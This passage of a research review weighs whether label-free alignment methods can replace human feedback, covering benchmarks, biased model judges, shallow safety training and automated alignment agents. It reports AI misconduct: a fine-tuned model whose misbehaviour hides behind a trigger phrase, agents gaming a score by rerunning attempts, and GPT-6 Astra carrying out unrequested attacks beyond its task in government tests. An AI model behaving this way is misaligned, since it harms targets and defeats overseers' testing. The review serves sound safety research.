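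The second benchmark, ETHICS, groups its questions by moral theory. ICM did best on commonsense morality and worst on utilitarian questions, which ask which of two outcomes is more pleasant:

| Questions | Model | Base model without examples | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 86% |
| Commonsense | Mistral 7B | 67% | 96% |
| Utilitarian | Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarian | Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 82% |
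| Utilitarian | Mistral 7B | 49% | 60% |

These scores measure agreement with particular people. ETHICS used English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, discarded ambiguous questions, and required a high level of agreement, such as four annotators out of five. A model trained largely on English web pages should easily reproduce the judgements on which such people agree. The benchmark can't show how ICM labels questions on which people disagree, or whether its labels would suit people elsewhere.

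Alizadeh and colleagues also tested for bias against particular groups. They combined 38 statements about human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 claims, such as "women have the right to equal pay". The base models gave the wrong answer for 12.0% of these claims on average and the chat models for 9.9%, while 4.1% of ICM's labels were wrong. ICM reduced errors by more than 60% for categories such as race and socioeconomic status. It helped least with religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

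People disagree strongly on those subjects, and perhaps the web text does not favour one answer clearly enough for coherence to settle on it. Some of the errors might also be factually correct answers, because the law in parts of the world denies certain groups some of these rights. All of the models made fewer errors when the claim was that a group "should have" the right.

### Groups with little text of their own

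A test of this kind shows whether a model affirms the rights of, say, Indigenous people, but not whether it can judge a question as members of an Indigenous community would. The evidence here about that ability is only indirect. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent the beliefs of many cultures because doing so helps them predict text. If they are right, a model may well have learned a minority's view, but as one of its less prominent concepts.

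That would be enough for a label-free method to miss it. Suppose that 95% of the texts about table manners treat eating with the hands as rude, and 5% treat it as normal and have their own rules about which hand to use. Both codes are coherent, and within each, one judgement helps to predict the next. A model asked to label manners as good or bad, without being told where the meal takes place, will probably start with the majority's code, and every label it adds will then support that code. The result would look coherent and accurate to anyone who shares the majority's manners.

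Developers can name the community in the prompt, but LIAR showed that a description doesn't always override a more salient concept. A model trained on only a little text from a community may also have learned more about its stereotype than about its customs.

### Values that differ between base models

Even the majority's values differ between models, because developers use different pretraining data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian, Thompson and colleagues studied ten leading reward models, four built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on Meta's Llama 3. They recorded how highly the models scored different answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In an earlier study by Christian and others, a Gemma-based reward model scored versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although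 the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

The new study used 54 variations of the question and a psychologists' word list that separates "agency" (individual goals such as success and ability) from "communion" (relationships such as family and friendship). Among the ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the pretrained models' next-word probabilities, before any post-training.

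They then treated the difference between two language models as if it were a reward. RLHF multiplies a response's probability by an amount that depends on its reward, so one can also work backwards and ask what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. The answer is proportional to log q − log p, where p is the probability Gemma gives a word and q the probability Llama gives it. On its own, this formula exaggerates differences between words that neither model would ever use, so the researchers multiplied it by the average of the two probabilities:

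score = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

In an invented example where Gemma outputs "Love" 50% of the time and Llama 10% of the time, the score for "Love" is 0.3 × (−1.61), or about −0.48. A nonsense word with probabilities of one in a billion and one in a trillion scores practically zero. For one pair of small instruction-tuned models, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models compared, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

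Human labels reduce such differences slowly. When the researchers trained reward models on identical preference data, the gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed the same. They needed about 100,000 preference pairs or more to close most of the gap, which would cost between $500,000 and $2 million at Lambert's prices. A reward model built on Qwen, which favoured communion even more than Gemma did, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Gemma and Llama reward models still differed strongly after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team's method is designed to preserve much of the original language model.

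One-word answers are a narrow test of values, and neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a mistake. Still, a reward model partly reflects its pretraining even when developers train it on human labels. Developers who use only the model's own labels have nothing to correct that influence, so they are also choosing values when they choose a base model.

### What a few human labels could rule out

The sun poems suggest that a small number of labels might be enough to correct a wrong concept. Suppose a model could judge poems by any of 1,000 unrelated tastes, each of which favours one poem in every pair. A wrong taste matches a human label about half the time, so each label rules out about half of the wrong tastes that remain. About one wrong taste is left after ten labels, and after twenty there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any are left.

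The calculation assumes that the tastes often disagree. In practice, concepts overlap, and a label rules out a concept only if the two conflict. This table shows how three concepts would label four invented political claims:

| Claim | "Is it true?" | "Is it left-wing?" | "Would the professor agree?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | yes |
| C | no | yes | yes |
| D | no | no | no |

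Labelling claim A as true and claim D as false doesn't show which concept the model should use. Labelling B as true rules out political leaning, and labelling C as false rules out both wrong concepts. A thousand labels on claims like A would help less than one on C. Supervised training can also lead a model to the wrong concept. *Probing the Probes*, a 2025 paper, reports that probes trained with labels often classify very accurately while relying heavily on features that merely accompany the concept.

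People also make mistakes, but these do little harm if they are independent. If labellers are right 84% of the time, five labels on claims like C will favour truth over the professor's opinion about 97% of the time. Shared mistakes do more harm, because if all the labellers tend to believe claims from their own political side, more labels from them will strengthen the wrong concept.

Human labels can also never rule out the concept of what a human labeller would say, because it agrees with every label by definition. Whether a model learns this concept or the truth hardly matters on questions that people can answer. But the two give different answers on questions that people get wrong, which is where researchers most want methods without labels. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit of supervision and say it is unclear whether methods with or without labels face the harder problem.

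How a method uses the labels also matters. Wen and colleagues started ICM's search on TruthfulQA with correct labels instead of random ones. Average accuracy was about the same but varied slightly less between runs. ICM already found the right concept on TruthfulQA, so the correct labels could do little to improve accuracy. But ICM can change its starting labels during the search, so a developer who wanted to use human labels to choose between concepts would have to keep them fixed, or use them after the search to choose between several complete sets of labels.

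LIAR would be a good place to test whether a few labels are enough, because researchers already know that the more salient concept there is the wrong one. They could give a label-free method 0, 4, 16, 64 or 256 human labels for claims in the dataset. They could choose some of the claims to label at random and others because several runs of the method disagree on them, much as Asghari and colleagues chose pairs on which their reward models disagreed. For comparison, they would train one model on the few labels alone and another on labels for the whole dataset. If 16 labels plus the unlabelled claims worked as well as the full set of labels, and 16 labels alone did not, the method would have used the labels to identify a concept that the model already had. If the method needed thousands of labels, it would have little advantage over ordinary supervised training.

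The labels should come from people with different politics who haven't seen the fact-checkers' verdicts, so that their mistakes are realistic. The same design could test values. Members of a community with little text online would label a few questions on which they differ from the majority, and the researchers would check whether the model then judged other questions as that community does. Christian and colleagues' reward models still differed after as many as 100,000 comparisons, but those comparisons weren't chosen to separate agency from communion. A few dozen chosen for that purpose might reduce the differences more.

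## Whether the reported successes hold up

Many researchers report that a method using little human feedback did as well as one using a lot. The value of such a result depends on who judged it, what the method was compared with, and how much uncounted human judgement went into it. Even a sound result may not hold in situations that the model's training didn't cover.

### The main comparisons

| Method | Human input used | Baseline | Judge | Result |
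|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA (Zhou and colleagues) | 1,000 selected answers | DaVinci003, trained with RLHF | Crowd workers | Equal or better 65% of the time |
| URIAL on Mistral 7B (Lin and colleagues) | Instructions and three examples | Developer's tuned version | GPT-4 and ChatGPT | 4.63 against 4.44 out of 5 |
| Internal Coherence Maximization (Wen and colleagues) | Prompts, a task description, a consistency rule | 5,000 human labels | Claude 4 Opus's reward model | Equal on average |
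| AlignEZ (Adila and colleagues) | Prompts, role descriptions | Edit based on human-labelled pairs | GPT-4 | Net win of 7.2 points against 7.4 |
| Constitutional AI (Bai and colleagues) | A short list of principles, prompts, labels for helpfulness | Human labels for helpfulness and harm | Crowd workers | Less harmful at equal helpfulness |
| AI feedback (Lee and colleagues) | Prompts, instructions, a tuned labeller | Human labels on the same pairs | People | Preferred 50–52% of the time |
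| Spread Preference Annotation (Kim and colleagues) | Prompts; 2,000 labels came from GPT-4 | 60,000 labels from GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 15.4% against 11.8%, adjusted for length |
| Weak labeller (Afzali and colleagues) | 30% of the human labels | All the human labels | Separate reward model | 68.8% against 66.4% |
| Advice on dilemmas (Kutasov and colleagues) | A constitution, a tuned Claude as writer | Same model without the advice | Anthropic's own tests | Misalignment fell from 22% to about 1% |

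People judged three of these comparisons. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, the two models differed only in the source of their labels. In the other two, the pretrained models or the annotators' instructions also differed.

Some apparent ties may also be real differences that the studies made too few comparisons to detect. If two models each win about half of n independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error on their win rates is roughly 1/√n. With 100 comparisons, the margin is 10 percentage points either way, so a model that appears to tie could have a true win rate of only 40%. Reducing the margin to 2 points takes about 2,500 comparisons.

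### Judges that prefer long answers

Language models judge most of the chat results because they are cheap to use. AlpacaEval, for instance, has a GPT-4 model compare answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline, another GPT-4 model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise but keep all the necessary information, the rate fell to 22.9%.

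To correct for this, they fitted a formula to the judge's choices:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(M + L + D)))

M is the difference between the models, L is the effect of the difference in length, and D is how hard the request is. Setting L to zero gives an estimate of the win rate at equal length. If M is 0.2, L is 0.6 and D is 0, this correction lowers the model's win rate from 69% to 55%.

With the correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction reduces Spread Preference Annotation's lead over the model trained on 60,000 labels from 11.1 points to 3.6.

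However, the correction removes only the bias it was designed for. Agreement with Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect goal, because in a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on Arena votes made a model's wrong answers more convincing.

People prefer longer answers too, though less than models do. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve model judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. The judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time, and people did 60.2% of the time. When the criterion was overall quality, the gap between judges and people vanished for responses of similar length and grew to 9.1 points when one response was at least twice as long.

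### Judges that prefer their own relatives

A judge that keeps choosing answers from its own model family may be biased, or the answers may be better. To separate these explanations, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families judge one another's answers to 194 prompts, showing each pair in both orders, and compared how different judges scored the same family's answers. Counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5, the Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average of 0.620 and the other three judges gave them 0.544, a family advantage of 7.6 points. Comparing Qwen's answers with the other families' answers under the Qwen judge alone would have put the advantage at 16 points, because Qwen's answers were also the best of the four.

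All four families had an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points. Much of it seems to come from familiarity. On average, a judge assigned each token of its own family's text about twice the probability it assigned to tokens of other text, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. If a model is trained on answers to which it already assigns high probability, and a related model then grades it, the score could rise without any improvement in the answers.

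*Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still overrated their own answers after a correction for length, though one small Llama model underrated its own.

The same preference can pass to a model through its training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had three "teachers", GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3, each answer 30,000 prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a base model on each set of answers. The teachers then judged the resulting "students" against one another. For each pair of students, Li and colleagues measured how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeded its average under the two teachers, as a percentage of that average. A student with a win rate of 60% under its own teacher and 40% under the other would score 20%, because 60 is 10 points above the average of 50. The score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students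 averaged 23.6% with Mistral as the base model and 27.9% with Qwen. It was close to zero for the GPT-4o and Llama students.

URIAL may have this problem because its examples imitate ChatGPT and GPT-4, which also graded the answers. GPT-4 supplied both sets of labels in the comparison between 2,000 and 60,000 labels, so any advantage should help both sides.

### Several judges with the same faults

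Averaging several judges would help if they made different mistakes. Mikhailov and colleagues found that their five best judges agreed with one another more than with people. The majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best single judge.

The five were wrong 38% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, all of them would be wrong on about 0.8% of comparisons (0.38⁵), but they all gave the same wrong verdict on 8.9%, usually by picking a winner where the annotators saw a tie. A verdict counts as wrong if it differs from a label that one annotator chose and a second person reviewed, so some of the errors may be the annotator's.

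Asking a judge for its reasons doesn't expose these mistakes. Mikhailov and colleagues showed readers the explanations without the responses and asked them which response each explanation favoured. When the judge's verdict was wrong, readers could still tell what it was from 87% of the explanations, so a wrong verdict can evidently come with a coherent argument.

### Scores from a model of human preferences

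Other comparisons depend on a reward model that human preference judgements usually helped train. Human judgement can therefore affect a method's test results even when the method leaves it out of training. This doesn't necessarily favour the method. Claude 4 Opus's reward model presumably learned from labels similar to Anthropic's human labels, so it probably suited the assistant trained on those labels better than the one trained without them. If so, the tie between the two is more impressive.

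A reward model can't penalise a fault it doesn't detect. If it slightly favours agreement, for example, it could give two assistants the same score even though one flatters users much more than the other.

### Questions the model may have seen before

A model may also do well on a public test because the answers were in its pretraining data. Wen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this explains their results with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). Before elicitation, the base Llama models were right only 48% of the time on GSM8K, 50% on Alpaca and 60% on TruthfulQA. The researchers also turned GSM8K and TruthfulQA into true-or-false questions, and Claude's pretraining data did not include the data they used to train the Claude assistant.

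The low starting scores are weak evidence that the model had not already memorised the answers. Shrivastava and colleagues traced part of the gap to a stray space in the prompt, and a model can memorise an answer yet fail to give it in an unfamiliar format. A method that only taught the model the format would then appear to have drawn out judgement. The argument about the Claude assistant covers its training data but not the test prompts, which came from RewardBench, a benchmark published in 2024. But both assistants started from the same base model, so contamination would probably have helped them about equally.

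### Human judgement in label-free methods

"Label-free" usually means that nobody labelled the training examples for that particular project. People still wrote most of the prompts, which show what users ask for, and described the quality the model should look for. In many cases, a model that had already been post-trained supplied the rest, such as Lee and colleagues' labels and Kutasov and colleagues' documents.

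Even gold labels may come from a language model. For GSM8K, Wen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the intermediate steps of each solution, so matching the gold labels partly meant matching Claude's judgments.

The post-training of earlier models also affects newer base models. Llama 3.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet came out well after ChatGPT, and their pretraining data probably included many conversations with assistants trained on human feedback. A base model that can write like a helpful assistant may have learned to do so from those conversations.

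Labels can also enter through the choice of settings. Wen and colleagues adjusted ICM's weight on mutual predictability according to how fast the search was running, without consulting any labels. But for Contrast-Consistent Search, they reported the best score from any layer and from either way of assigning true and false, which a developer couldn't have identified without gold labels. This made ICM's advantage look smaller than it would be in practice.

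This hidden input matters a great deal for the claim that pretraining can replace human feedback. If every useful labeller first had to learn from people, the method gets more use out of human feedback but still depends on it. Much of the input doesn't matter to a developer who only wants a cheaper assistant, because someone else has already paid for that input.

### A comparison at equal cost

Researchers could test which kind of training is better value by starting with a base model whose pretraining data is public, such as Olmo 3, and searching that data for test questions and assistant conversations. They would then give three teams $50,000 each. The first could buy up to 5,000 human labels at $10 per comparison. The second would buy no labels and could spend the money on computing. The third might buy 500 expert labels at $50 each and spend the other $25,000 on having the model extend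 them. Every team would have to count staff time and the cost of writing prompts and principles.

The second team should run its method twice, once with a post-trained model as labeller and once with only the base model. The difference in results would show how much the method depends on earlier human feedback.

People who had no part in the training would then compare the assistants' answers without knowing which was which, with enough time to check facts. Models could also judge the answers if they came from families that had supplied no labels or text, and if they were shown each pair in both orders. With 2,500 human comparisons, the evaluation would cost about $25,000 per pair of assistants. The researchers should decide beforehand how small a difference counts as a match. Repeating the experiment with $500,000 per team would test whether human labels gain an advantage as the data grows,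 as gold labels did in Shrivastava and colleagues' larger runs.

### Safety in the first few words

A model can pass an ordinary safety test because it has learned how to begin a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the next-token probabilities of base and safety-trained models at each position in harmful answers. The probabilities differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that, which means safety training had mostly changed how a response starts.

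Base models can already complete a refusal if they are given its first words. On 330 harmful requests, the base version of Llama 2 gave a harmful response 68.6% of the time. When Qi and colleagues started its response with one of five short refusals, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%. In ordinary text, a sentence that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, so training can make a model look safe by changing little more than its opening words.

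This training offers much less protection if a response doesn't start with a refusal. The protection is also easy to lose, because later fine-tuning most changes the model's predictions for the same early tokens. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write example refusals don't write examples that start by complying and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses at once never produces responses that start by complying, so it can't learn to recover from them.

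The tuned Llama 2 in this experiment was trained on more than a million human comparisons, so a large amount of human feedback doesn't prevent the problem. Chen and colleagues likewise found that base and tuned models differ most in the first ten or so tokens. They reproduced Llama 2's safety by changing only its last layer. After further fine-tuning had damaged a model's safety, reattaching such a last-layer change restored 88% of the lost alignment.

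Qi and colleagues made models more robust by adding training examples in which a response starts badly and then turns into a refusal. Ordinary training has little effect later in a response because, according to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), a model with a long stretch of text to continue tends to stay consistent with it. At those positions, the training signal is weak and the probabilities stay close to the base model's.

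The tuned model may still contain the relevant knowledge. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into a response and reports that a tuned model's activations there clearly separate harmful responses from harmless ones, even far into the text.

Better use of the same kind of data can also help. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, sorted preference pairs by how closely the model's own answer resembled the safe response rather than the unsafe one, and trained on the easiest pairs first. They divided training into three stages and updated the reference model after each. This reduced harmful responses on unfamiliar tests by 13.6 percentage points compared with ordinary DPO, and matched it with 75% of the data. The effect also extended beyond the first few tokens of the response.

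Before training, Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to classify responses in two popular datasets as safe or unsafe. It classified 82.2% of the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe, because annotators had only chosen the safer of two bad answers. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, it classified 87.2% of the rejected responses as safe. Several of the studies that claim to match human labels used HH-RLHF, where the human labels are evidently a poor guide to safety. However, GPT-4o-mini also graded the final models, so the experiment depends entirely on how one model classifies safety.

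### Small datasets that spread bad behaviour

Fine-tuning on relatively few examples can change a model's behavior far beyond the subject of those examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant put security flaws into code without telling the user. The fine-tuned model then gave misaligned answers, such as claims that AI should rule over people, about 20% of the time on a selected set of open questions unrelated to programming. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

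Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. Its general misbehaviour depended on the phrase too, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

The generalisation that makes three million tokens of good advice so effective can therefore also make a small amount of bad data harmful. A careless error also has more effect in a set of 1,000 examples than in a million comparisons. But one person can read 1,000 examples, and the damage may be easy to repair. OpenAI researchers reported later in 2025, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. Such quick damage and repair suggest that a little training can change which of its learned characters a model plays, but they don't suggest that the change will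 last through further training.

### Alignment research by AI agents

In August 2026, Anthropic published a large test of how much can be done with small amounts of data. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix in small open models: sycophancy, compliance with disguised harmful requests, obedience to instructions hidden in data, power-seeking, deception, unsupported claims, social bias, privacy violations, exploiting badly specified goals, and concealing uncertainty. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and shared their results. In each attempt, they could train a model for about 30 minutes.

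For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 is therefore a share of one half. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. That mean is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so the agents could not score well by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

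Chen and colleagues banned training data from the agents, any stronger model, or the benchmarks. A second Claude model checked the code before each run. About three-quarters of the methods trained the small model on its own outputs, so the improvement didn't come from imitating a better model. But the small models had already been instruction-tuned, so the results don't show what pretraining alone supplies.

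The researchers also hid one benchmark per fault from the agents. The highest-scoring method beat the untreated model on all ten hidden benchmarks, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In multi-turn conversations, where an automated auditor generates new situations, the treated models did better for almost every fault. The gains didn't generalise when the agents had only one benchmark to optimise, so the variety of tests seems to have mattered.

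Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and graded those conversations, so Claude was involved at every stage. The check on general ability was also lenient, rejecting a method only for a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods may have improved safety partly by making the models less helpful.

The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could pick the best of about 150 attempts. A monitor caught agents cheating in 2.4% of attempts, mostly by rerunning a method hoping for a luckier score, but none of those attempts became a reported result.

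In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After more than 50 attempts, it found a set of about 2,400 examples that brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The result is impressive for so little data, but the early version had already had some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had optimised for this audit. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether gains from their methods survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

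### Release failures in autumn 2026

Even a new commercial model can fail safety tests. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

The Next Web described tests of its predecessor the same month, in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

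OpenAI has used human feedback, AI feedback and training on written policies, but having these methods available did not prevent the failures. The tests can't show which method fell short, because there was no model trained without that method to compare against. The newer model may have failed more often partly because it was better at carrying out attacks. In both cases, agents went beyond their instructions, which a test of whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests would not have revealed.

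### Testing whether alignment lasts

Researchers could also use the assistants from the equal-cost comparison to test which training has lasting effects. They would give each assistant the same further training, first on ordinary examples such as coding and then with reinforcement learning on long agent tasks. They would test the assistants before and after each stage, and spend the same amount per assistant on any repairs.

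An outside group should write the tests after the alignment training has finished and keep them secret. The tests should include agent tasks, long conversations and responses that start badly. People who don't know how each assistant was trained should read the transcripts, because model judges might share a blind spot with the model that wrote the training data.

Detecting rare failures takes many runs. If a model behaves well in all of n independent runs, we can be about 95% confident that its true failure rate in the situations tested is below 3/n. A hundred runs without a failure rule out only rates above 3%, and ruling out rates above one in a thousand takes about 3,000.
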